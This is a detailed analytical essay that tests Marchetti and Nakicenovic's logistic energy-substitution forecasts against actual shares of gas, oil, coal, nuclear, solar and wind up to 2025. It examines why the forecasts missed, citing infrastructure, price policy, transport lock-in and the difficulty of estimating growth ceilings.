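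Grübler and Nakicenovic attributed the recent stagnation in gas use to the difficulty of winning new customers, a slow world economy and cheap oil, and expected the surplus of gas to disappear within a few years. They also noted a difference from earlier periods that fitted the model less well. In the United States, wood and then coal had each supplied more than half of all energy for decades, but oil had peaked just short of half, and since then three fuels had shared the market without any one dominating. They still projected that gas would become dominant, but this difference now looks like an early sign of the stable shares that followed.

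Ausubel, Grubler and Nakicenovic (1988) made the largest claim in *Carbon dioxide emissions in a methane economy*. In their model, gas was the leading source for fifty years and peaked near 70% of world supply. They estimated that atmospheric carbon dioxide would peak at about 450 parts per million if energy use per person stayed constant, and would approach 600 if the world average rose to the American level by 2100. Both figures were lower than in other scenarios of the time, though they still expected global warming to be a major concern throughout the twenty-first century. The low figures depended on the fuel mix, because gas emits about 40% less carbon dioxide than coal for the same energy. Coal has kept more than a quarter of the market, so the estimates assumed a much cleaner energy supply than the world has had so far.

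The wording softened in the following decade. Nakicenovic's *Energy Gases* (1994) described a methane economy as a bridge to hydrogen. *Global Natural Gas Perspectives* (2000), a report for the International Gas Union by Nakićenović, Gritsevskyi and colleagues, stated that gas "holds great promise as an energy source of choice" for the new century. The charts had shown gas with half of the market by then. The report made the promise conditional on huge new energy grids, above all across Eurasia. Nakicenovic's *Methane as an energy source for the 21st century* (2002) listed a shift to gas as one option beside higher efficiency, renewable energy and nuclear power.

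Modis observes that IIASA's publications nevertheless kept the substitution model unchanged as late as 2002, and Devezas and colleagues were surprised that its newer forecasts did not discuss the deviations. The institute's other work relied less on the model's straight lines. In 1995 IIASA and the World Energy Council published six scenarios, including one in which oil and gas run short and the world returns to coal, which the substitution model rules out.

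### Pipes, prices and power stations

Scarcity does not explain the shortfall. The report for the International Gas Union found that discoveries had far outpaced growth in consumption and that gas was much more abundant than experts had believed ten years earlier. Marchetti correctly expected people to find more of it.

Moving the gas was a bigger problem. Tankers can carry oil to any port, but gas has to travel through a pipeline or be cooled to about −160 °C, shipped as a liquid and warmed again at the other end. Marchetti called the cost of long-distance transport the "black side" of his rosy picture. The largest pipelines, 1.5 metres across, could carry gas about 3,000 kilometres at a reasonable cost. The cost per unit falls roughly in proportion to the diameter, so a 3-metre pipe could reach 6,000 kilometres. It would also carry about seven times as much gas. He also suggested turning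 gas into methanol, a liquid fuel, at the wellhead. Neither 3-metre pipes nor methanol became the main way to move gas.

Smil gives infrastructure as the general reason why energy transitions are slow, since companies must finance and build very large systems before a new fuel can spread. If distance matters as much as this implies, the share of gas should be high near the big fields and low far from them. The Energy Institute's regional data for 2025 fit this well:

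| Region | Gas's share of the region's energy | Region's share of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and neighbouring countries (CIS) | 54.5% | 6.8% |
| Middle East | 53.1% | 7.0% |
| North America | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Africa | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Europe | 24.1% | 12.0% |
| South and Central America | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| Asia-Pacific | 12.4% | 47.3% |

Iran gets 70% of its energy from gas, about the peak share that Ausubel and colleagues expected for the whole world. China gets 10% and India 6%. The Asia-Pacific region pulls the world average down because it uses almost half of the world's energy, but it explains only part of the shortfall. Gas supplies 36.5% of energy in the rest of the world, still far below the forecast 52%.

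Long-term contracts in Europe and Japan also tied the price of gas to that of oil, the fuel it was supposed to replace, so both became more expensive in the 1970s. When oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, customers had less reason to switch away from it, which is one of the difficulties that Grübler and Nakicenovic mentioned. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had already seen prices matter in the United States, where power stations burned more gas and less oil between 1955 and 1970 than the trend lines indicated. Marchetti and Nakicenovic attributed this to price regulation that kept gas cheaper than oil, and treated it as a temporary disturbance because oil soon recovered.

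Governments also kept gas out of power stations because they considered it too scarce to burn in boilers. The European Community restricted its use there from 1975 to 1991, and the United States barred it from most new plants from 1978 to 1987. These rules left the fastest-growing part of the energy market to coal and nuclear power in the years when gas had to grow most for the forecast to hold.

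The restrictions cannot explain why gas's share of world energy has barely changed since they ended. By 2000, according to Nakićenović and colleagues, combined-cycle gas plants were more efficient than any other commercial type of thermal power station. These plants use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, and they were usually also the cheapest choice wherever pipelines existed. Gas now generates 41% of American electricity. Its world share stayed nearly flat partly because the largest new electricity markets, China and India, had coal nearby and gas far away.

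Road transport was another obstacle to gas, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic foresaw. Their lines showed oil virtually disappearing from Belgium and the Netherlands by 1990 and from West Germany by 2000. They found this "a bit hard to swallow on technical grounds" and wondered what cars would run on, suggesting liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. Most vehicles kept using petrol and diesel, which left transport almost closed to gas. Without transport, gas could have reached 60 or 70% of all energy only by supplying almost all other uses.

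### Shale gas and the shocks since 2022

When Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that gas would become the dominant energy source in the United States, they asked whether the country would have to import liquefied gas. Instead, drilling companies learned to extract gas from shale. American production rose from 740 billion cubic metres in 2015 to 1,074 billion in 2025, about 30% of the world total, and the country now supplies a quarter of the world's liquefied gas exports.

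The share of gas in American energy use rose from about 29% to 35% over the same ten years. This is a slope of roughly 0.027 a year, little more than half of what the world line required, even though the country had abundant gas, low prices and a complete pipeline network. The rise had a modest effect on the world average because the United States uses less than a sixth of the world's energy. If its gas share had stayed at 29%, the world share in 2025 would have been about 24.2% instead of 25.1%. Exports also supported gas use in other countries, so the full effect of shale was probably somewhat larger.

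Since 2022, importers have had reasons to use less gas. Russian pipelines carried about 40% of Europe's gas imports in 2021, but most of that supply stopped after the invasion of Ukraine. Europe replaced much of it with American liquefied gas, and prices rose for all importers of liquefied gas. In the European Union, gas-fired power generation fell by 15% between 2021 and 2025, while wind and solar power grew from 19% to 30% of electricity.

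Pakistan could not get enough of these cargoes in 2022. Households and businesses bought cheap solar panels, and solar power grew from 3% to 22% of the country's electricity in four years. The government has since cancelled gas deliveries planned for 2026 and 2027. In 2025, gas fell from 43% to 39% of Pakistan's energy.

These losses hardly show in the world figures up to 2025, because consumption kept growing in the Middle East and North America. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 hurts Asia more directly. India imports about half of its gas, and 60% of those imports came from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. China bought nearly a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar.

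Modis's newer forecast gives a rough idea of how much the earlier shocks had already set gas back. He used data up to 2020 and a much flatter line for gas than Marchetti's, rising to 31% of the market in 2050. He expected gas to supply 160 exajoules in 2025, or 26% of world energy. It supplied 151 exajoules, or 23.2% by the substitution method, which his data used.

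## Oil: the disputed case

Coal and gas clearly left Marchetti's lines, but researchers disagree about oil. Devezas and colleagues report that oil supplied about 37% of world energy at the end of the twentieth century, compared with a forecast of 25%. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2019) used data up to 2017 and found that only oil had behaved as the model predicted, apart from persistent deviations in the last ten years. When Modis extended the data to 2020, the deviations had lasted fifteen years. His analyses therefore date oil's departure from its line to between about 2005 and 2007, whereas Devezas and colleagues found a large gap by 2000.

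### Oil's path since the 1860s

In *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, Smil writes that oil took about fifty years from the start of commercial production in the 1860s to reach 10% of the world market, and another thirty years to reach about 25%. It overtook coal in 1965. Its share peaked at 48% in 1973 and had fallen to less than 37% by 2008. In the Energy Institute's data for 2025, oil's share is 33.5%, or 31.0% under the substitution method.

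### What the charts left for oil

Oil had the residual share in the model until about 2000, so its forecast depended entirely on the other lines. A rough reconstruction uses the gas line fitted in 1978, a coal line that falls by 0.045 a year to 10% in 2000, and a nuclear line that rises from 1% in 1970 to 6% in 2000:

| Year | Gas | Coal | Nuclear | Left for oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 36% | 18% | 2% | 44% |
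| 1990 | 42% | 15% | 3% | 40% |
| 1995 | 48% | 12% | 4% | 36% |
| 2000 | 54% | 10% | 6% | 30% |
| 2005 | 60% | 8% | 8% | 24% |

The last column includes a little firewood. On this chart oil still has about 30% of the market in 2000 and doesn't fall to 25% until about 2005.

The 25% forecast for oil in 2000 probably comes from a chart with a nuclear share above 6%. The model's shares must add up to 100%, but the forecasts that Devezas and colleagues give, with nuclear power at 6%, add up to only 93%. In his 1984 paper, Marchetti assumed that in 2000 nuclear power would have 10% and solfus, his hypothetical combination of solar energy and fusion, 1%. These assumptions leave oil with 25%. A different guess about new sources can therefore change the oil forecast by about five percentage points.

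Devezas and colleagues added recent data to Marchetti's 1977 chart, while Modis used the 1987 version. The later chart may not use later data, since Marchetti still divided the past from the future at 1974 in his 1984 paper. According to Modis, solfus enters the 1987 chart with 1% in the mid-2020s, 25 years later than in the 1984 paper, but this delay would add at most one percentage point to oil's share in 2000.

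The lines for coal and gas matter much more. Marchetti cannot have adjusted them much to recent data, because Modis finds that both fuels had been deviating from their lines on the 1987 chart since the mid-1960s. If those lines were close to the ones in the table, coal and gas would leave only 36% for oil in 2000, even without any nuclear power. The choice of chart may explain why one forecast is 25% and another 30%, but it does not bring the forecast up to the actual share of 37%.

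### Counting rules and the logistic scale

IIASA's world data included firewood and left out hydropower. Devezas and colleagues' actual shares for oil, gas and coal add up to 87%. The other 13% is too much for nuclear power alone, so their total evidently includes hydropower. Removing hydropower, at about 6% of the total, would raise oil from 37% to 39%. Adding firewood, if it supplied a tenth of all energy, would then lower oil to about 35%. Together, the two corrections would lower oil's share by only about two percentage points, leaving it well above its line.

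The older data differ too. A printout in Nakicenovic's software manual lists oil's share as about 44% in 1974, while Smil gives 48% for 1973. Oil's share is unlikely to have dropped that far in one year, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two datasets. Continuing IIASA's series with modern figures may therefore raise oil's share by several percentage points where the two series meet. At the rate of decline forecast for the rest of the century, oil's share would take between four and five years to fall by four points.

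Modis took his recent data from BP's annual review, which BP restated in exajoules between his two studies. He says the restatement changed his results significantly, but it did not change his verdict on oil.

The main reason for the disagreement is how each study measures a miss. Devezas and colleagues compare percentages of the market. Modis judges the fit on a logistic chart, which compresses differences near the middle. The gaps in 2000 look like this on the two scales:

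| Source | Forecast | Actual | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the chart's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, reconstructed forecast | 30% | 37% | 7 | 3% |
| Oil, forecast in Devezas and colleagues | 25% | 37% | 12 | 6% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 15 | 12% |
| Gas | 52% | 25% | 27 | 13% |

On a chart measuring ten centimetres from 1% to 99%, oil would be only three to six millimetres above its line in 2000, while coal and gas would be more than a centimetre from theirs. By 2005 the gap for oil on the reconstructed chart had doubled to about six millimetres, which fits the date Modis gives.

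Modis is therefore right that oil stayed closer to its line than coal or gas did, and for longer. But Devezas and colleagues' measure is more useful for planning energy supplies, because a planner who relied on the charts in the 1970s would have underestimated oil's share in 2000 by between a fifth and a third.

Oil's better fit is also weak evidence for the model. Oil's share was forecast as the remainder after the other sources, so the forecast could look right for years if the errors in the others cancelled, as they did in the back-test on American oil. In 2000, coal's share was 15 points above its forecast, which offset more than half of the 27-point shortfall in gas.

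### The decline since 2000

Oil is now losing share much more slowly than the 1970s line implied. Its share fell from 37% in 2000 to 31.0% in 2025, a slope of about −0.011 a year on the logistic scale. That is a fifth of the pace in the reconstructed forecast, which was falling by about 0.055 a year in 2000, when oil was due to begin its straight decline. If the actual pace continues, oil will still have more than 10% of the market in 2150. On the forecast line, oil would have had about 10% in 2025, or 60 exajoules of that year's total, but the world used 201 exajoules of oil.

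In a 1984 paper, Marchetti calculated that the world would burn oil equivalent to 210 billion tons of coal between 1975 and 2050, assuming that total energy use grew by 3% a year. Annual oil use was equivalent to about 3.4 billion tons of coal in 1974 and 6.9 billion in 2025. Even allowing for the slump after 1979, consumption from 1975 to 2025 probably came to about 250 billion tons. That is already more than he expected by 2050, although total energy use grew more slowly than he assumed.

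Modis's newer forecast also had oil declining too quickly. He expected oil to supply 175 exajoules in 2025, or 28% of world energy. One likely reason for the error is that he based the declining trend for coal and oil on the years 2012 to 2020, and people travelled much less in 2020 because of the pandemic.

### West Germany without oil

The sharpest national forecast in the 1979 report was that oil would "virtually disappear" as a primary energy source in West Germany by 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's data showed that oil had become dominant there after the war, with a time constant of about 25 years. They thought data up to 1965 would have been enough to predict oil's peak around 1973, so they attributed the peak to forces within the German economy rather than to the oil crisis.

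The model forecast oil's disappearance mainly because it projected rapid growth in gas. The time constant for gas was 15 years, which gives a slope of 0.31 a year. At that slope, a fuel goes from 10% of the market to 90% in just over 14 years. With nuclear power growing as well, the model left oil with almost no market share by the end of the century.

In 2000, oil supplied about 38% of reunified Germany's primary energy and gas about 21%. Oil's share was probably somewhat higher in the former West Germany, because East Germany had relied mainly on lignite. The forecast was wrong by nearly two-fifths of the market, a far larger error than in the world forecast for the same year.

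Marchetti and Nakicenovic themselves wondered what cars would run on without oil. One of their suggestions for Germany was methanol, perhaps made from lignite. They also thought nuclear plants with spare capacity might produce synthetic fuels, which would make the disappearance of oil "a little more plausible".

In discussing Belgium, they favoured methanol because it would remain compatible with petrol, which drivers would need on long journeys. They considered electric and hydrogen cars possible in principle but not very probable by the mid-1990s. They were right about that, but they kept their forecast and concluded that, if the method could predict, something drastic would happen to cars within twenty years, most likely in Belgium, the Netherlands or West Germany.

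### Transport, the market without a substitute

Marchetti and Nakicenovic also examined the energy delivered to West German homes, offices and factories, leaving out transport. Oil competed there with coal and with three networks that supplied electricity, gas and hot water. A household could replace its oil boiler with a gas boiler or connect to district heating. Drivers had no comparable choice, because a car built for petrol needs petrol or something very similar, and a driver who buys a different kind of car needs somewhere to refuel it.

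Transport was thus a locked segment, closed to oil's rivals. In a hypothetical example, oil has half of the market and declines with a slope of 0.045 a year. In one case, newcomers can compete for all of its uses. In the other, transport accounts for a fifth of the whole market and runs only on oil, so oil declines at that slope only in the remaining four-fifths:

| Oil's share | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 27 | Year 54 |
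|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked segment | 50% | 39% | 23% | 8% |
| Transport locked | 50% | 42% | 32% | 24% |

After ten years the two cases differ by only three percentage points, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. After 54 years oil's share is three times as large in the second case. This helps explain why researchers can disagree for decades about when oil left its line. The real decline was even slower than in the second case, so transport cannot be the only cause. Gas also took less of the heating and electricity markets than the charts implied.

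Smil explains why oil was hard to displace. The industry extracts it in more than a hundred countries and moves it with about 3,000 large tankers and more than 300,000 miles of pipelines. He values this infrastructure at well over $5 trillion. Manufacturers and drivers also tend to keep engines whose faults they know and that any garage can repair. Mercedes-Benz built the first diesel car in 1936, but diesels did not pass 15% of new car sales in the larger European Union countries until the 1990s.

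Even that change did not reduce the need for oil, because diesel fuel also comes from oil. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) found that technologies within road vehicles replaced one another much faster than primary energy sources did. Carmakers could therefore improve engines, or switch to new types, without opening the fuel market to gas or nuclear power.

Electric cars have begun to open the car market to other energy sources, about half a century after the point where the charts showed oil starting to decline. The IEA counted more than 17 million sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. That was over a fifth of all new cars, and the agency expected the share to reach about a quarter in 2025. Electric cars can use power from coal, gas, nuclear plants, wind or sunlight, so these sources can now compete with oil for drivers.

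The effect on oil's share is still small because cars last many years. At the end of 2024, only about 4% of the cars on the road were electric. New cars make up roughly 6% of the world's fleet each year, so if a quarter of them are electric, the electric share of the fleet rises by about one and a half percentage points a year. The IEA estimates that electric vehicles saved about 1.3 million barrels of oil a day in 2024, a little over 1% of world consumption. Without that saving, oil's share of world energy would have been only about a third of a percentage point higher. Electric cars can replace oil in only part of the locked segment, because long-distance ships and aircraft still run almost entirely on oil and the chemical industry uses it as a raw material.

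## Nuclear, solar and wind: forecasting sources with almost no history

The lines for coal, oil and gas were based on decades of data, but nuclear power had passed 1% of the world market only in the early 1970s. Solar energy and fusion had no measurable share. Marchetti and Nakicenovic called nuclear power the weakest point of their fifty-year forecast because they knew where its line started but not how steeply it would rise.

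### How they drew the nuclear line

Marchetti and Nakicenovic estimated the slope of nuclear power's line from construction plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 88 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1977, which they estimated to be about 2% of world primary energy. Plants already planned or under construction would bring capacity to at least 430 gigawatts by 1990. They calculated that this would give nuclear power 5 to 10% of the market, depending on whether total energy use grew by 3% or 2% a year. That range is too wide, since an extra percentage point of growth adds only about 12% to total energy use over 12 years. If 88 gigawatts made 2%, then 430 gigawatts would have made 7 or 8%. To allow for delays, they settled on a 6% share in 2000, ten years after the date in the plans.

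The history of other fuels suggested slower growth. Coal, oil and gas had risen at almost the same rate, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that they assumed an equal rate for nuclear power. But a line that starts at 1% in 1970 and has oil's slope of 0.049 a year reaches only 4.2% in 2000. The line that reaches 6% in 2000 has a slope of 0.061 and a time constant of 75 years, so it was a compromise between the builders' plans and the older fuels' growth rates. The more optimistic line, which reaches 10% in 2000, has a slope of 0.080 and gives nuclear power half of the world market in about 2027.

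Their forecast for West Germany was also below the official plans, which implied nuclear energy equivalent to 90 million tons of coal in 1985. Their line gave 50 million tons, which they considered "presumably realistic as a lower limit". They added that the fate of nuclear power there should become clear within ten years. Germany has since closed all its reactors.

### Right in 2000, wrong afterwards

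By 2000 the world had 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, according to the data in Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*. At the 75% utilization and 33% efficiency that Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed, this capacity is equivalent to about 25 exajoules a year. The curve that Modis fitted to world energy use implies a little over 400 exajoules for 2000, so nuclear power had about 6% of the market, as forecast.

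| Year | Line at oil's slope | Line through 6% in 2000 | Line through 10% in 2000 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 2000 | 4.2% | 6% | 10% | about 6% |
| 2025 | 13% | 23% | 45% | 5.2% |

The line for nuclear power had the least evidence behind it but gave the best forecast for 2000, partly by luck. Nuclear power at first grew much faster than the line and then levelled off, so the two met around 2000. Capacity rose from 133 gigawatts in 1980 to 318 in 1990, but was still only about 378 gigawatts in mid-2025, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). It has yet to reach the 430 gigawatts given for 1990 in the IAEA's list.

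Output has been just as flat. Reactors generated 2,660 terawatt-hours in 2006 and 2,667 in 2024, according to Innovation News Network's *WNA's 2025 Performance Report*. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives 2,702 for 2025. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 17.5% in 1996 to about 9% because total supply kept growing.

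The substitution model cannot produce such a plateau. A source may leave its rising line only when it is the oldest one still growing, and gas, which is older than nuclear power, was still growing. The kink at 2 or 3% allows a young source to slow down, but it must keep rising afterwards. Refitting the line to the years since 2000 would give a slightly negative slope. The model would then treat nuclear power as a declining source, and under its rules a declining source can never recover.

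Nuclear power did follow an S-curve when measured by capacity instead of market share. Hansen and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its capacity and found a ceiling of 364 to 376 gigawatts, with the fastest growth in 1982 or 1983. Marchetti and Nakicenovic used the right kind of curve but set its ceiling too high, because they assumed that nuclear power could eventually take the whole market.

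Several causes contributed to the early ceiling. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Evans and Nam blame for ending nuclear power's growth, cannot have started the slowdown. The world added 113 gigawatts between 1980 and 1985 but only 72 in the next five years, and most of the plants that opened in the late 1980s had been decided on before the accident, because reactors take years to build. Cost was another obstacle. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025) note in *Electricity in international comparison* that reactors in France became more expensive as the country built more of them, partly because of stricter safety requirements. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, operators permanently closed many more plants.

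Old reactors also began closing about as fast as new ones opened. Over the past two decades, the world started 104 reactors and closed 101. China started 51 of them and closed none, so the number in the rest of the world fell by 48. RenewEconomy reports that 404 reactors were operating at the beginning of 2026, down from a peak of 438 in 2002.

### "Go nuclear or bust"

In his 1974 Moscow lecture, Marchetti ruled out solar energy or fusion gaining a "sizable fraction" of the market before 2050, and he did not expect coal to return. That left "the narrow choice: go nuclear or bust".

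Nuclear power's share stopped rising at about 6%, and coal, oil and gas, which were supposed to lose share to it, still supply 86% of primary energy by the physical energy content method.

The substitution method at 40% efficiency is better for comparing solar and wind power with the old charts, for the reasons given at the start. By that method, solar power had 3.9% of world primary energy in 2025, wind power 3.8% and nuclear power 3.9%. Nuclear power's share is 5.2% by the physical content method.

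Their growth rates differ more than their shares. The Energy Institute reports that solar generation rose by 30% in 2025 and wind generation by 8.2%. Solar output therefore grew by about 650 terawatt-hours, while nuclear output grew by about 35. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar power also contributed the most to the growth of the world's energy supply, the first time a modern renewable source had led.

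Wind and solar generation grew fivefold between 2015 and 2025. By the substitution method, this raised their combined share from about 1.8% to 7.7%, a slope of 0.15 a year, which is three times as steep as the lines for oil and gas. Solar alone rose at roughly 0.22 a year, which gives a time constant of about 21 years. No energy source in Marchetti and Nakicenovic's world data had sustained a rate close to that.

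Their 1979 forecast that solar energy would play a negligible role over the next fifty years held for most of that time. In 2015 solar power still had less than half a percent of the market. The 1974 claim covers another 25 years, and Marchetti never said what share he would call sizeable. If solar power's growth slowed immediately to the old slope of oil and gas, which he considered slow, solar would still have 12% of the market in 2050, and wind and solar together would have 22%. His claim can now hold only if solar power grows more slowly than oil and gas did.

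The error came from treating the time constant as a property of the whole energy system that applied to every new source. Kleidon and colleagues attribute solar power's rapid growth to a feedback between cost and demand. Subsidies, such as Germany's from the early 2000s, created a market for expensive panels. Larger production made the panels cheaper, and lower prices attracted more buyers. Nuclear reactors did not benefit from this feedback, at least in France.

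Wind power may be behaving more as Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected, with a kink in its line soon after it reached 2 or 3% of the market. The line's slope averaged about 0.10 over the past decade but was only about 0.06 in 2025, close to the slopes of the older fuels. One year is weak evidence, and solar power has passed the same level without slowing.

### Solfus

Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their scenario for Solfus "completely hypothetical". They introduced it to the world chart at a 1% market share in 2000 and gave it the same slope as nuclear power. Its purpose was technical: it allowed nuclear power to peak and decline like the other fuels instead of taking the whole market. Solfus would not affect nuclear power until about 2050.

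In the 1987 version of the chart, Solfus reaches 1% in the mid-2020s. Solar power reached 1% in about 2023 by the physical content method, very close to the forecast, and in about 2019 by the substitution method. Modis writes that Marchetti "seems to have been on the right side, at least to some extent".

Marchetti deserves very little credit for the date. The forecaster chooses when a new source enters the model, so Marchetti set the year himself, and in the 1979 report he and Nakicenovic had chosen 2000. The world had 1.3 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2000, about one two-thousandth of today's. Solfus also included fusion, which still supplies no commercial energy.

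The slope was wrong too. If Solfus started from 1% in 2025 and rose as steeply as the 6% nuclear line, it would not reach solar power's present share of 3.9% until the late 2040s. A planner who trusted the chart would have been prepared for solar power's arrival but not for how fast it grew.

### A ceiling that did not hold

Many later forecasters have fitted logistic curves to the capacity of solar and wind power instead of their market share. They then have to estimate each curve's ceiling, which Marchetti set at 100% of the market.

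Hansen and colleagues did this with data up to 2015. The percentage growth of wind power had been falling for years and that of solar power had dropped after 2010, which they read as the first half of an S-curve. Their fit had wind and solar capacity levelling off at about 1,600 gigawatts around 2030. A more optimistic version, which included the industry's own forecasts, gave 1,800. They suggested several possible causes, including that solar plants all produce at the same hours, which pushes down the price of their electricity.

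By the end of 2025, the world had 2,397 gigawatts of solar capacity and 1,291 of wind, according to IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). Together they were twice the optimistic ceiling, five years early. The 95% confidence interval for the solar ceiling alone had been 314 to 397 gigawatts, and solar capacity is six times the upper end. Such an interval covers only the scatter of the data around the curve, on the assumption that the curve itself is right.

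The data gave reason to doubt the fit, which put solar power's midpoint in 2013 or 2014. Yearly additions should have shrunk after the midpoint, but worldwide they grew from 39 gigawatts in 2014 to 51 in 2015.

Rypdal (2017) objected soon afterwards that the available data were not enough to distinguish logistic from exponential growth. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, also considered a power law, under which the percentage growth rate falls but growth never stops. A falling percentage growth rate therefore does not show that a ceiling exists.

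### Two ceilings for the same data

The difficulty is easy to reproduce with the wind data in Hansen and colleagues' paper. The table below shows two logistic curves, fitted by least squares on the logistic scale to world wind capacity from 2000 to 2010. One assumes a ceiling of 1,000 gigawatts and the other 5,000.

| Wind capacity, gigawatts | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 61 | 190 | 456 | 915 |
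| Curve with a ceiling of 5,000 | 60 | 195 | 592 | 2,981 |
| Actual | 59 | 198 | 433 | 1,291 |

Both curves fit all eleven years to within 6%. The gap between them grows from 5 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 2,000 in 2025. The curve with the higher ceiling fits the early data slightly better, but the one with the lower ceiling was much closer to actual capacity in 2015. By 2025, actual capacity had passed that lower ceiling.

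The reason is the same as for a locked segment. If *P* is the capacity and *L* the ceiling, the fractional growth rate is a(1 − P/L), where *a* is the initial rate, so the ceiling has little effect while *P* is small compared with *L*. In 2010 the two curves imply growth of about 20% and 23% a year. Actual growth varied between 21% and 37% over the decade, so a difference of three percentage points was too small to detect.

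The ceiling of a logistic curve becomes clear only near the midpoint, where yearly additions stop increasing. Nuclear power was easier to forecast because it had already passed its midpoint by 1985. Hansen and colleagues report that a fit to data from before that year would have put its ceiling within 20% of the true one.

### What forecasters do about the ceiling

One solution is still to choose the ceiling in advance, as Marchetti did. Kleidon and colleagues set it at 100% of electricity generation. They plotted the ratio of wind and solar generation to all other generation on a logarithmic axis from 2000 to 2024, and found nearly straight and parallel lines for Germany, the European Union, the United States, China, India and the world. They conclude that wind and solar power will dominate electricity generation.

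The parallel lines are good evidence of a common pattern of growth, but they reveal little about where it will end. Wind and solar supplied 17% of the world's electricity in 2025. If their share could never exceed 60%, the slope of their line would now be only 14% lower than at the start, and a few years of unusually fast growth could hide the difference. Electricity is also only about 22% of the energy that reaches final users, so even if wind and solar generated all of it, most of that energy would still come from other sources.

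Others assume the ceiling or take it from published scenarios. In an essay on decarbonization, the economist Michael Grubb sketched Britain's electricity transition with assumed maximum shares of 75% for gas and 50% for renewables. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Beyond 2050*, fitted their curves to scenarios from the IEA, Shell and others, which supplied the final capacity. They wanted to know how many panels and turbines the world would later have to replace each year. Taking the ceiling from scenarios is reasonable for that purpose, but the fitted curves cannot then be used to forecast the ceiling itself.

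*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measured the steepest part of the curve, which avoided the need to estimate the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the fastest yearly growth is aL/4, where a is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. An initial rate of 0.2 with a ceiling of 20% of electricity gives one percentage point a year, and so does a rate of 0.1 with a ceiling of 40%. A forecaster can therefore know the fastest yearly growth quite well without knowing the ceiling.

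The researchers studied the 60 largest electricity markets and found that growth had already stopped accelerating in most countries where wind and solar power were established. Countries that started later did not grow faster. Peak growth across countries averaged 0.8% of national electricity supply per year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar power. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C required the whole world to exceed 1.3% for wind and 1.4% for solar. Solar power grew fastest in Chile, at 1.8%, and the fastest large country was Japan, at 1.1%, according to the researchers' summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*.

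Solar power has since grown faster than these limits. The 650 terawatt-hours added in 2025 were 2.0% of the world's electricity, a higher percentage than Chile had added at its fastest. The maximum speeds accurately described past growth, but many of the countries had not yet reached their real maximum.

Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, a successor to the 2021 study. Growth often comes in pulses, which tend to follow policy changes. In Australia and China, for example, solar power growth slowed and then became faster than before. A curve fitted during the slowdown would put the ceiling too low, because the slowdown looks like the approach to the ceiling.

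Their model, PROLONG, tries to allow for this. They simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries, each with its own starting date and one or two pulses of growth. A machine-learning program then learned how the early national figures in these worlds related to the later global outcome, and they applied it to real data. In a back-test with data up to 2015, the methods gave these shares of the world's electricity in 2023:

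| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve fitted to world data | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve fitted to world data | 13% | 12% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The logistic curve underestimated solar power by a factor of more than three, and the exponential curve overestimated it by a factor of more than two. PROLONG was much more accurate, and it also beat the simpler methods on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. However, like Marchetti and Nakicenovic, Jakhmola and colleagues designed their method after they knew how these histories had turned out.

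The model's forecasts can now be compared with newer data. The median forecast for solar power's share of the world's electricity in 2030 is 12.3%, and the 95th percentile is 18.1%. Solar's share rose by about 1.8 percentage points in 2025, to 8.7%. At that pace, it would reach the 2030 median in 2027 and come close to the 95th percentile in 2030. For 2050, the 5th percentile is 9.8% and the 95th is 46.5%. Solar could reach the lower figure within a year.

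## Attempts to restore the straight lines by regrouping

After coal, gas and oil departed from their straight lines, some researchers suspected that Marchetti had grouped the energy sources wrongly. If two fuels act as one competitor, or if he overlooked a competitor, a better grouping might restore the straight lines. Devezas and colleagues tried this in 2008, and Modis tried it in his 2019 paper and again in the later chapter with data up to 2020. They chose different groups and arrived at different forecasts.

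### Oil and gas as one fuel

Devezas and colleagues noticed that gas entered the world market only about twenty years after oil, which arrived in the 1880s, a short gap compared with those between the other arrivals on Marchetti's chart. They merged the two into "fluid fossil fuels". Oil and gas have similar geological origins and often lie in the same places. The same companies often extract both, with similar technology, and move them through pipes. Their main uses complement each other, since gas provides heat and oil provides transport fuel. The ratio between their shares had also been fairly constant.

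With data up to 1974, the merged series gave a tidier sequence in which wood, coal and fluid fuels followed one another at regular intervals. Each dominated for about two Kondratieff waves, the supposed economic cycles of roughly fifty years.

Peterka's theory offers some support for the merger. In his equations, two sources with equal costs grow at the same rate, so their sum behaves exactly like a single source. But this requires the ratio between them to stay constant, and the ratio of oil's share to gas's fell from more than 2 in the early 1970s to about 1.5 in 2000 and 1.3 in 2025.

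Merging oil and gas also does not make Marchetti's forecast accurate. He predicted shares of 25% for oil and 52% for gas in 2000, a total of 77%, but the actual total was 62%. The errors for the two fuels partly cancel, but the sum is still off by 15 percentage points, as is the forecast for coal. Devezas and colleagues therefore needed another competitor to explain why the shares had flattened.

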